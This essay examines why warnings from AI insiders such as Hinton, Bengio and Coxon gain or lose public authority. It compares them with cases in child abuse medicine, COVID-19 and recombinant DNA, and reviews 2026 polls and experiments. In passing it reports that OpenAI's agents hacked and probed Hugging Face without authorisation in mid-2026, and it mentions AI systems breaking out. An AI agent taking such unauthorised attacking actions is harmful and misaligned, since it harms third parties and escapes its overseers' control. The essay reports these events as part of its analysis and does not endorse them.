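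Sceptics can lack independence as well. Goldman notes that a bias can affect a whole discipline, and career AI researchers all share the reason Bengio described for believing that their work is harmless. Surveys can have the same problem. Saeri and colleagues asked some participants to nominate colleagues, then showed everyone the group's answers before they revised their own, so the 272 experts gave fewer than 272 independent opinions.

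The most useful additional opinion would come from someone who had reached it in a different way. A security specialist who has never met Hinton and reads the records of what the agents did at Hugging Face, expecting to find an ordinary software fault, could tell us more than another of Hinton's former students.

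## How expert claims gain and lose authority

A security specialist with a well-founded opinion about AI still needs people to act on it. Sociologists have studied how experts gain and lose this deference in disputes over other dangers, including some where it later became fairly clear who was right.

### How radiologists drew attention to child abuse

In 1860 the French forensic pathologist Ambroise Tardieu published 32 cases of cruelty to children and urged doctors to denounce such crimes. Nineteen years later he complained that the study "did not draw attention" (Crane, 2015, *The bones tell a story*). In the late 1950s American doctors were still blaming beaten children's injuries on brittle bones or unexplained bleeding disorders.

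In his 1977 article *The "Discovery" of Child Abuse*, the sociologist Stephen Pfohl asked why this changed soon afterwards, and why paediatric radiologists, the specialists who read children's X-rays, did so much to change it. Family doctors who suspected a beating had to confront the parents, whom they tended to regard as their clients, and might have to testify in court. Radiologists worked from the X-ray film and rarely met the parents.

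In 1946 one of them, John Caffey, described six babies with bleeding inside the skull and broken bones in their arms and legs. None had a bone disease, and nobody had reported an accident. Caffey concluded that injuries had caused the fractures but accused no one. In 1955 Paul Woolley and William Evans reported that babies like these developed no new fractures while away from home. The paediatrician Henry Kempe made the accusation plainly in 1962, in an article with four co-authors, including the radiologist Frederic Silverman. He called the condition the battered child syndrome, and Crane, in a later book, quotes him as saying he wanted a "jazzy title" to get physicians' attention. Four American states passed laws in 1963 that required doctors to report suspected abuse, and by 1967 every state had one.

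Pfohl thought the radiologists had a good deal to gain from detecting abuse. Their speciality had low prestige because they seldom treated patients or made life-or-death decisions. Detecting abuse brought them closer to that kind of work and allied them with paediatricians and psychiatrists, who ranked higher. The word "syndrome" also helped doctors as a whole, because it made the beating of a child a medical matter for them to diagnose and manage, when the police might otherwise have taken it over.

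There is better evidence that radiologists benefited from speaking up about child abuse than that they did so in order to benefit. Seven years passed between Caffey's article and the next one, a long delay if they wanted prestige. Crane also found that doctors soon invited social workers, teachers and neighbours to help protect children, which they would be unlikely to do if they were guarding a monopoly. The specialities did compete, though. An eye doctor wrote that only trained ophthalmologists could see certain signs, and a skin specialist claimed a special role in interpreting bruises. This rivalry has no bearing on whether parents were beating their children. According to Pleck (1987), in *Pediatric Awakening*, later studies found child abuse across the country and in every social class.

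### Who counts as an expert, and for how long

Experts also argue about who else counts as an expert. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) gave the name "boundary-work" to the way scientists describe science to set it apart from its competitors. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more public money and respect for science, described it as a source of useful facts when contrasting it with religion and as a search for pure theory when contrasting it with engineering. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is both practical and theoretical.

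Scientists draw lines around their field to extend their authority into other people's fields, to shut out rivals, or to avoid blame for what others do with their work. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists kept phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull, out of the university and the main scientific society. The anatomists had posts and reputations to protect, but they were also right about phrenology. In the AI debate, Michael I. Jordan drew a similar line when he said that many of the young people at the labs are not really engineers, and founders draw another when they say that the danger lies with less careful companies.

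Even accepted experts have to compete for attention. Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in 1988 that public attention is a scarce resource. Newspapers, television programmes and legislatures each have a limited "carrying capacity", so problems compete for space and need new drama to keep it. Climate scientists' warnings attracted little public attention until the heat and drought of the American summer of 1988. The release of ChatGPT probably drew attention in the same way to warnings about AI, which researchers had been publishing for years. By the same reasoning, experts can lose public attention because nothing new has happened, even if no one has refuted them.

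The public defers to different professions at different times. In *Beyond Case Studies*, Best (2015) writes that Protestant clergy arbitrated many social problems at the start of the twentieth century, and psychotherapists did so in mid-century. Economists and neuroscientists have been more active lately. He suggests that claims-makers with little direct experience of a problem are more likely to rely on an ideology, such as a professional outlook, with its own standard causes and remedies. If the public now defers to computer scientists, reporters will ask them about jobs, schools and war, and they may treat each as an engineering problem.

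The sociologist Frank Furedi, in *Bringing Historical Dimensions Into the Study of Social Problems*, reserves the term "authority" for the ability to guide others without having to argue or threaten. Medieval claims-makers could appeal to a religious tradition that their opponents shared. Modern ones have no such common source, so scientists seek support from celebrities, and governments seek it from scientists. Furedi thinks that when people have to justify their authority, it is already weakening. By that standard, Yoshua Bengio's long written replies to objections are a sign of weak authority, though they also give readers arguments they can check when judging whether he is right.

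### Official experts and COVID-19

In *COVID-19 and U.S. Disputes Over Authority, 2020–2021* (2022), Best and Monahan ask why American health officials had to fight for their authority even though governments have agencies with trained staff and established procedures for dealing with epidemics. They divide the people who made claims about the disease into four groups, according to whether they had relevant expertise and whether they held public office. The alliances among the groups changed from one issue to the next.

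The earliest disputes about COVID were over counting cases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency, insisted on creating the standard test for the virus. Its first version did not work, and a better one came too late to catch the early spread. The Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to license tests that outside scientists had devised. Hospital reports could take days to reach federal agencies, so people outside government built the COVID Tracking Project, and journalists and even some official agencies began to treat its figures as authoritative. Meanwhile President Trump and many commentators were saying that the danger was exaggerated. The official experts had to answer politicians who thought the government was doing too much, as well as other scientists who wanted it to do more.

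Excess deaths were strong evidence that the US government was not exaggerating COVID-19 deaths. Epidemiologists calculate them by subtracting the deaths they would expect, based on recent years, from the deaths that occurred, so the total does not depend on the causes listed on death certificates. The United States had more than 522,000 excess deaths in 2020, and researchers attributed about 72 per cent of them to COVID-19. Yet in a poll published in November 2021, 38 per cent of respondents said they had heard that the government was exaggerating the deaths and believed it. Another 22 per cent had heard it and were not sure.

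US health officials did lasting damage to their own credibility with their advice on masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 29 February 2020 the Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks because medical supplies were scarce. A week later Anthony Fauci, who became the government's best-known expert on the disease, said on television that people had no reason to walk around in one. The CDC soon recommended that people wear them. Experts inside and outside government then largely agreed, and most people wore masks at least sometimes, but opponents kept citing the reversal as proof that nobody should trust the experts.

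Vaccines brought the widest agreement. In 2021 experts of both kinds, the Biden administration and most state and local officials supported vaccination, with clear evidence that it reduced infections and deaths. Roughly 25 to 30 per cent of the population still stayed unvaccinated. When governments and employers began to require vaccination, opponents could argue about freedom instead of medicine, and immunologists have no special authority on freedom. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a federal vaccine rule for employees of large businesses.

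Expert advice still guided most policy, most news coverage and what most people did, and Best and Monahan do not conclude that the experts failed. But the officials could no longer define the problem unchallenged, partly because of their own mistakes and partly because of changes in the media. Cable television and the internet had replaced a few large audiences with many smaller, more like-minded ones, which made it easier to make a claim but harder to reach everyone with it. Geoffrey Hinton faced the same conditions when he left Google.

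### The same four groups in the AI debate

Governments now have some experts on advanced AI, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both test models. All four groups therefore have members in the AI debate.

| | COVID-19 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with expertise | Scientists at the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and state health agencies | Testers at the British and American government institutes |
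| Officials without expertise | The president, members of Congress, governors and their appointees | Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders, Ursula von der Leyen |
| Experts outside government | Scientists at universities and companies, science journalists | Hinton, Bengio, Yann LeCun, Jacob Coxon |
| Non-experts outside government | Media commentators, clergy, business leaders, people on social media | Pope Leo XIV, Henry Kissinger (in 2023), columnists and podcast hosts |

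The comparison is inexact in several ways. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei count as outside government, but they decide what their companies build, whereas no one in the COVID-19 column ran a business that produced the hazard. People also move between the groups. Elon Musk led a cost-cutting effort for the Trump administration in 2025, and Bengio chairs a safety report that governments commissioned.

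The official experts on AI are much weaker than the CDC was. The British institute was founded only in 2023 and has needed companies' permission to test their models before release. The government already redefined the institute's job in February 2025, when it changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias. The American government removed "Safety" from its own institute's name that June.

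It is also much harder to show that someone is wrong about human extinction, because there is no running count to check the claim against. Many early claims about COVID-19 were about what would happen next, a type Joel Best has written about separately as "middle-range future claims", and some could be checked very quickly. In March 2020 a law professor forecast fewer than 500 American deaths, a figure he later changed to 5,000, and the official count passed both within weeks.

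### Where an expert's authority runs out

Experts lose influence when they contradict each other, whichever of them is right. Once outside scientists were questioning the federal figures, untrained commentators could present their own doubts as one more opinion. LeCun's dissent has a similar effect. A senator who dislikes regulation can cite LeCun, a Turing Award winner, and most voters cannot tell whether LeCun has answered Hinton's arguments.

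People remember when experts reverse their positions, but they don't always hold it against them. Officials lost credibility when they changed their advice on masks, while Bengio became more interesting to reporters, and quite possibly more persuasive, when he changed his mind. The officials had discouraged the public from buying masks partly to save them for hospital staff, so their first statement didn't look like an honest report on whether masks worked. Bengio had apparently believed what he said before ChatGPT, and he explained what had changed. Altman's turn against licensing is more like the reversal on masks, because listeners can suspect that he said what suited his company both times.

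Someone can also be right about a danger without knowing what to do about it. Caffey recognised that an X-ray could show that a child had been injured but not who had done it, and it does not help a judge decide whether to take the child away. Bengio wants AI developers to carry liability insurance. Whether that would work depends on how insurers would price a disaster that has never happened, which economists and lawyers understand better than he does.

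Experts need allies and reporters, but relying on them can damage the experts' credibility. In March 2020 Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, praised Trump for being attentive to the scientific literature. Best and Monahan suggest that officials made statements like this to keep their access to the administration, and scientists outside government were sceptical. In 2026 Hinton spoke to senators at a private briefing that Sanders convened. Sanders is one of the most left-wing members of the Senate, so his help may make some Republicans less willing to listen to Hinton.

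### The geneticists and Bill Joy

The evidence for these limits comes mostly from one epidemic. Two earlier alarms, both raised by people who worked in technology or science, show whether the limits apply more widely.

In July 1974 eleven American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, and the signatories feared that someone might accidentally make bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. Their chairman, Paul Berg, had already postponed one of his own experiments. Researchers almost everywhere seem to have observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that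 matched the estimated danger, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar rules for the scientists it funded.

The geneticists ran into some of the same trouble as the health officials. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon said he regretted it. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not want to leave the remedy to scientists and held up some of the work at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed it. But Berg and his colleagues were asking for changes in laboratory procedure, which was their own area of expertise, and they had a funding agency to enforce those changes.

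The scientists also tried to protect their independence. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings largely off the agenda, and scientists later lobbied against bills in Congress that would have regulated the research. They gave up several months of experiments because of their warning, but it helped them stay in charge of the rest.

The agency began to relax its rules in the late 1970s, as researchers found little sign of the harm they had feared. Since the early 1980s, people with diabetes have injected insulin made by genetically altered bacteria. Berg's warning succeeded even though the danger was probably smaller than the signatories had thought.

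Bill Joy's warning reached a large audience but had little effect on policy. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine in April 2000. He wrote that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics might be able to copy themselves, and that a small group could misuse them without the rare materials that a nuclear weapon requires. Many readers remembered "grey goo", a scenario the engineer Eric Drexler had described in 1986, in which a swarm of tiny machines turns everything around it into more machines. Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning giving up research that was too dangerous.

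Joy's expertise was in computing. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, soon argued that self-copying machines of this kind were impossible. No funding agency supported relinquishment, which would have required whole fields to stop. In 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years, although it also asked for research on the social effects. By 2004 Drexler himself was playing down grey goo, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, was more concerned about whether very small particles might be toxic. Joy joined a venture capital firm in 2005. No grey goo has appeared. His essay also warned about machines more intelligent than people, and it is not yet known whether he was right about them.

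Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest a warning changes policy more easily when the people giving it can carry out the remedy themselves. Hinton and Coxon are in Joy's position, since neither can stop a training run. Altman and Amodei could stop one, as Berg stopped his own experiment, but they are competing for billions of dollars of investment and Berg was not. Even in genetics, commercial interest followed quickly. Stanford University applied in November 1974 to patent the method of joining DNA, which two of the letter's signatories had helped invent.

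### Insiders who get less of a hearing

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. She and several co-authors had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the energy used to train large language models, the prejudices in the text they learn from, and people's tendency to see understanding in any fluent sentence. Google's managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately.

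Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said that she had resigned, that the authors had not left enough time for internal review, and that the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. Thousands of people, including many Google employees, signed a letter of protest.

Gebru would do well on the tests people usually apply to a departing employee, since she lost her job and anyone could read the paper once it came out. In May 2023 CNN asked Hinton about Google employees who had raised concerns before him, including Gebru. He replied that their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Meredith Whittaker, who had organised protests at Google before leaving in 2019, objected that the harms AI was already doing to Black people, women and insecure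 workers were existential for them. Hinton later told Rolling Stone that people urgently needed to confront the discrimination happening now, but that he still thought being replaced by a more intelligent machine was the more serious threat to humanity.

Hinton was comparing the size of two harms, and if AI might kill everyone, he is right about which is larger. But Gebru's concerns were better documented than his, and a warning does not have to be about extinction to deserve a senior colleague's support. Whittaker makes a fair point about who suffers, though she stretches "existential" to cover something Hinton did not mean.

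Gebru's departure made headlines around the world, but it did not set off the kind of discussion among heads of government that followed in 2023. She spoke two years before ChatGPT, about harms that make less dramatic news than extinction. She also ranked well below Hinton at Google, and she is a Black woman in a field with very few. Any of these could explain the difference, but comparing the two cannot show which mattered most, because they differ in all these ways.

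Other people who helped to build AI have ranked lower in Howard Becker's hierarchy of credibility. In January 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train a system to filter such material out of ChatGPT. Some said the work had traumatised them. They had experience of how companies make these systems that few executives had, but they are rarely introduced as insiders when they speak about AI.

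Critics say that constructionists tend to overlook people like this. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins raised the problem in 1989 in an essay on Black women's poverty. Best and Monahan trace much of the problem to method. A researcher who wants to explain a law starts from the law and works backwards through newspapers and congressional hearings, where prominent people do most of the talking. Failed campaigns drop out because they seem to have led nowhere. The finished account is tidier than the events were and focuses on the people who won. Best and Monahan concede the criticism has some validity, and they recommend studying disputes while they are still messy.

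Their own four groups have some of the same fault. Neither people who caught COVID-19 nor the nurses who looked after them have their own group. In the AI version, a person refused a loan by a faulty program is in the same group as the Pope. Experts can also displace the people they are trying to help. Crane points out that the X-ray drew attention to children's injuries but could also distract doctors from what the children said.

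### Why a claim's success is not evidence for it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by how people came to hold it. Constructionists explain how people come to hold beliefs about social problems, so their readers are especially likely to make this mistake.

The cases above show that a claim's success is only loosely connected to its truth. Tardieu was right about cruelty to children, and almost nobody listened. Kempe said much the same a century later, with better publicity and help from a profession that stood to gain, and every state changed its law. Best and Harris mention Salem, Massachusetts, where the authorities took accusations of witchcraft very seriously in the late seventeenth century. A sociologist could explain the Salem trials and the child abuse laws in similar terms, by looking at who made the accusations, what standing they had and which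 officials supported them, even though only the child abuse was real.

The history of a belief can still be relevant. As with Bengio's change of mind, it matters whether the belief would have arisen even if it were false. Much of the public probably learned to fear AI from ChatGPT and from headlines about the "godfather of AI", both of which would have appeared whether or not people could control advanced AI. The spread of that fear is therefore poor evidence that AI is dangerous, though its origin is not evidence that AI is safe. Woolley and Evans investigated whether parents were breaking their babies' bones by looking at what happened to the babies away from home, so they did not have to ask why other doctors believed or doubted it.

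## Whether insiders' warnings changed opinion and policy

By the end of September 2026, AI insiders had briefed American senators and the UN Security Council on a danger that few politicians had discussed four years earlier. It is tempting to conclude that their warnings had worked. But a warning can have four separate effects, and each needs its own evidence:

- press coverage: journalists write more about the danger. A count of articles before and after the warning would show this.
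- public concern: more people think AI could cause a catastrophe. Pollsters have to ask the same question before and after, because a change of wording can move the answers more than an event does.
- support for policy: more people want a pause or new rules. This also takes a repeated question, ideally one that makes people choose between alternatives.
- action: governments or companies do something they would not otherwise have done. Dates help here, since a warning cannot explain a plan that somebody had already made.

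### Press coverage

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. After the launch, coverage of AI rose tenfold, experts and political leaders became more prominent, and writers linked AI with danger more often. Geoffrey Hinton left Google five months after the launch, when only one month of the study period remained. Reporters probably became interested in AI more because of ChatGPT than because of insiders' warnings, and then sought out the insiders.

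Reporters tend to rely on the same few AI experts. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space in 30 years of British and American news.

Jacob Coxon was not on any such list when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, but he still received coverage. By 10 September, CBS News had interviewed him for *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. Hopkins (2026) reported 104 million views on X in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, a newsletter sent the day after the resignation. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it must be much smaller. To find out whether Coxon increased the total coverage of AI's dangers or only displaced other stories about them, someone would have to repeat the 2023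 count for autumn 2026.

### Experiments on who gives the warning

Researchers can isolate the effect of a speaker by giving the same message to randomly chosen groups and changing only the name attached to it. The experiments on converts and on speakers who argue against their own interest did roughly this, but they didn't test warnings about AI.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read one of four short texts or, in the control group, none. Each text either praised AI for saving energy or criticised it for using so much, and came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the control group averaged 8.5. Criticism from a scientist lowered the rating by 28.4 points, and criticism from a news outlet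 lowered it by 30.4. Praise from a scientist raised it by 20.4 points, and praise from a news outlet raised it by 20.7.

The content of the message mattered a great deal, but who delivered it hardly mattered. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. With that many outcomes, one result like this could easily be chance.

This experiment may not tell us much about warnings of extinction, however. The news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions carried some scientific authority. Readers can also easily believe that data centres use electricity. A claim that AI could kill everyone is much harder to judge from its content, so people may rely more on who makes it.

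*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment that compared six sources of information about AI risk: an AI system, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, and popular science commentators. Each of the 635 adult participants spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post from one of these sources on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about either a visible or an invisible risk of AI. Participants reported their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post, as well as how credible they found the information and how much they feared AI. About 106 people saw each source, enough to detect a fairly large difference between two sources but not a small one. Zhang released the raw data in June 2026, apparently before any paper reported the results.

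The scientists and AI companies in the Chinese experiment roughly correspond to the pioneers and founders, but the experiment had no equivalent of a former employee. No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether an AI scientist, an executive or a former employee gives a warning about extinction. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, since researchers could attribute the same paragraph to a Turing Award winner, a chief executive, someone who has just resigned, or nobody.

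The closest evidence on whether executives' warnings persuade people comes from focus groups. Engagious, an opinion research company, played scripts about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In late July 2026 the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August sessions the company replaced the three men with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

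That suggests an incident persuades people better than a founder does, at least among conservatives. But Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, focus groups are small, and the company changed other things too. For example, the August script admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. Participants in the July sessions also supported all six proposed policies, including a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People may therefore support the law an insider wants even if the insider's warning does not frighten them.

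### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about AI for many years. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

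About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after it. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies went on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 per cent to 56.9 per cent, with 29 people raising their estimates, 6 lowering them and 54 leaving them unchanged. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

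The survey shows that people who are new to the argument can change their views considerably in an hour, while people who already know it mostly don't. It can't show how the public would react, because these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title and were already at 50 per cent before the talk. Listeners may also give the answer they think the speaker wants, even anonymously, and without a control group of similar people hearing a different talk, nobody can say how much of the rise came from that. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk.

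Even if the whole rise was genuine, the survey could not separate the effect of Soares as a speaker from the effect of his arguments. He has not worked at a frontier lab, so he is not an insider in the sense used here. Finding out whether Hinton or Coxon would have changed the audience's views more would require a comparison with another speaker making the same case.

### The case that warnings do not mobilise people

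In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued that three years of prominent warnings had failed to produce a public movement. They accepted that about 60 per cent of people in various polls said they were worried about losing control of AI, but argued that the worry was not salient, meaning that people ranked AI well below other problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the four co-authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. When people named important problems unprompted, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

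Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the founders signed the one-sentence statement, but remained very low overall. The first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park that November, had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

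A survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four messages, and people chose the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. A typical person answered 15 questions and saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction did worst overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth out of six.

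Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to care about things they cannot connect with their own lives. All three are plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly on warnings about AI. The message test is also limited, because picking a message from a list is much easier than signing a petition, and a message that finishes last of six may still have some effect.

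They explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved the public even though nuclear war also threatens extinction. Viewers already knew about Hiroshima, they argue, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. By that reasoning, warnings about AI should work better once people have a real event to point to. Other analysts expected the same. In June 2026 The Argument, an American magazine, published a conversation in which Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to make voters care about AI.

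### From Hugging Face to the White House

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, one of several unauthorised hacks that summer by AI tools that companies were testing. The employees' letter about pacing AI development, which Amodei also signed, came at the end of the month. The Straits Times reported that in August OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks and resumed under tighter controls. The pause and new controls were one of the clearest changes in a company's behaviour that year, and they came before Coxon resigned.

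Coxon resigned on 8 September. The same AFP report in The Straits Times mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists. The report appeared the day after Coxon's posts, so Sanders and Casar had almost certainly begun drafting the bill before they heard of him.

By 16 September, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slower development, and Hinton spoke at Sanders's private Senate briefing that day. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes another senator, Chris Van Hollen, demanding compulsory safeguards and testing. A week later, Altman, Amodei and Bengio addressed the Security Council. That meeting alone is weak evidence of change, because the Council had first discussed AI in 2023, when a co-founder of Anthropic briefed it.

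President Trump's stated position moved further than most. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, he called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

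Trump may have been responding to the insiders' warnings or to worry among many of his own voters. His choice of an intelligence chief to lead the task force suggests that he was also thinking about China and national security. Creating a task force commits a president to very little, so it is better evidence that the subject had become hard to ignore than that his policy had changed.

### Polls before and after

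Five polls give a rough picture of American concern about the end of humanity: YouGov (2023), a survey reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a Yahoo News poll cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an early-2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, and a Politico poll covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

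| When | Source | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | MarketingProfs | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo News, in SmarterArticles | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Early 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
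| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico, in The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |

The September 2026 figure is ten points higher than the one from October 2025, but the two polls asked different questions. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance might call that a moderate risk but not call extinction likely, so the later poll would probably have given a higher figure even if nobody had changed their mind.

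YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026. Among conservatives, it went from 45 to 44 per cent. The rise among liberals is too large to be noise, but it could have happened at any point in those almost three years.

In June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. By 18–21 September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). These questions differ too, but the wider gap fits what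 Engagious had found in July, when the founders' warnings worked on liberals but not on conservatives. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people were following their own politicians. Trump made his "hoax" remark while Politico was conducting its poll, and Sanders was the most visible politician on the other side.

Still, the parties differ more in how strongly their voters worry than in whether they worry. In the Politico poll, 60 per cent of 2024 Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters.

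In the same poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, while 26 per cent thought, as some critics do, that the warnings were marketing. People who think a founder is sincere may still not trust that founder with the technology. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did.

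Support for slowing AI development was already high before the autumn. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 59 per cent said AI was moving too quickly. In the September Politico poll, 48 per cent said that AI was good enough and that development should pause, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same week, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 69 per cent backed a six-month pause, but the question probably overstated support because it told people that 1,000 technology leaders had called for one and mentioned no competing benefit. These figures do not show that support for a pause grew because of what insiders said in 2026.

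### Whether the autumn refuted the mobilisation argument

The September polls are consistent with the argument of Trippenbach and colleagues, who never denied that people worry about AI when a pollster asks. Refuting them would take evidence that people had started ranking AI among the most important problems, joining campaigns, giving money or choosing candidates because of it. SmarterArticles argued on 12 October that none of this had happened, and that people had read the warning and gone back to their chatbots. But its main figures come from the October 2025 poll, so they cannot show how people behaved after Coxon's resignation.

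The autumn does count against a stronger part of their argument, that politicians will not act against entrenched interests until the public makes them. Senators and the president responded within weeks, with no mass movement behind them. However, they were not simply acting against the companies, since the heads of the largest ones were also asking for a slowdown. And in those weeks politicians mostly held briefings, proposed bills and set up a task force. Trippenbach and colleagues could fairly reply that a law with real costs for the industry would be a better test.

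### Separating the resignation from the attack

Coxon cited the attack on Hugging Face as one of his reasons for resigning, so some people who became worried after hearing him may have been worried by the attack itself, which they first heard about from him. If so, it makes little sense to ask how much of their change of opinion was due to Coxon and how much to the attack, because it depended on both the attack happening and Coxon publicising it.

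Other events in the same few days make Coxon's effect even harder to measure. Evan Hubinger publicly backed him, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement may have persuaded some people that AI was more capable than they had thought. The Express Tribune reported on 16 September that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings from several people, so comparing countries would not isolate Coxon's effect either.

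When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February with a letter about a world in peril, there had been no attack like July's, and no political response on the scale of September's seems to have followed. No employee publicly resigned over the July attack, and most people in the August focus groups had not heard of it. In September the public had both the resignation and the attack to think about. This suggests that each had more effect because of the other, but the comparison rests on three episodes that differed in many other ways.

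The polls in the table are months apart and use different questions, so they can't show whether opinion jumped between 7 and 10 September, which would point to the resignation and the replies to it, or rose steadily from July, which would point to the attacks. A daily tracking poll with the same question all summer would have helped distinguish the two.

An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning people to read about the attack, about a resignation with no mention of the attack, about both, or about neither. If about half of the people who read neither are worried, researchers would need roughly 3,200 participants to have a good chance of detecting a five-point effect of either story. They would need about four times as many to detect whether reading both has an extra effect of that size, beyond the sum of the separate effects. They would also need people who had not already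 heard both stories, which is probably impossible in the United States now. Instead, they could write the materials in advance and run the experiment the next time an employee resigns or an AI system breaks out, before most people have seen the news.
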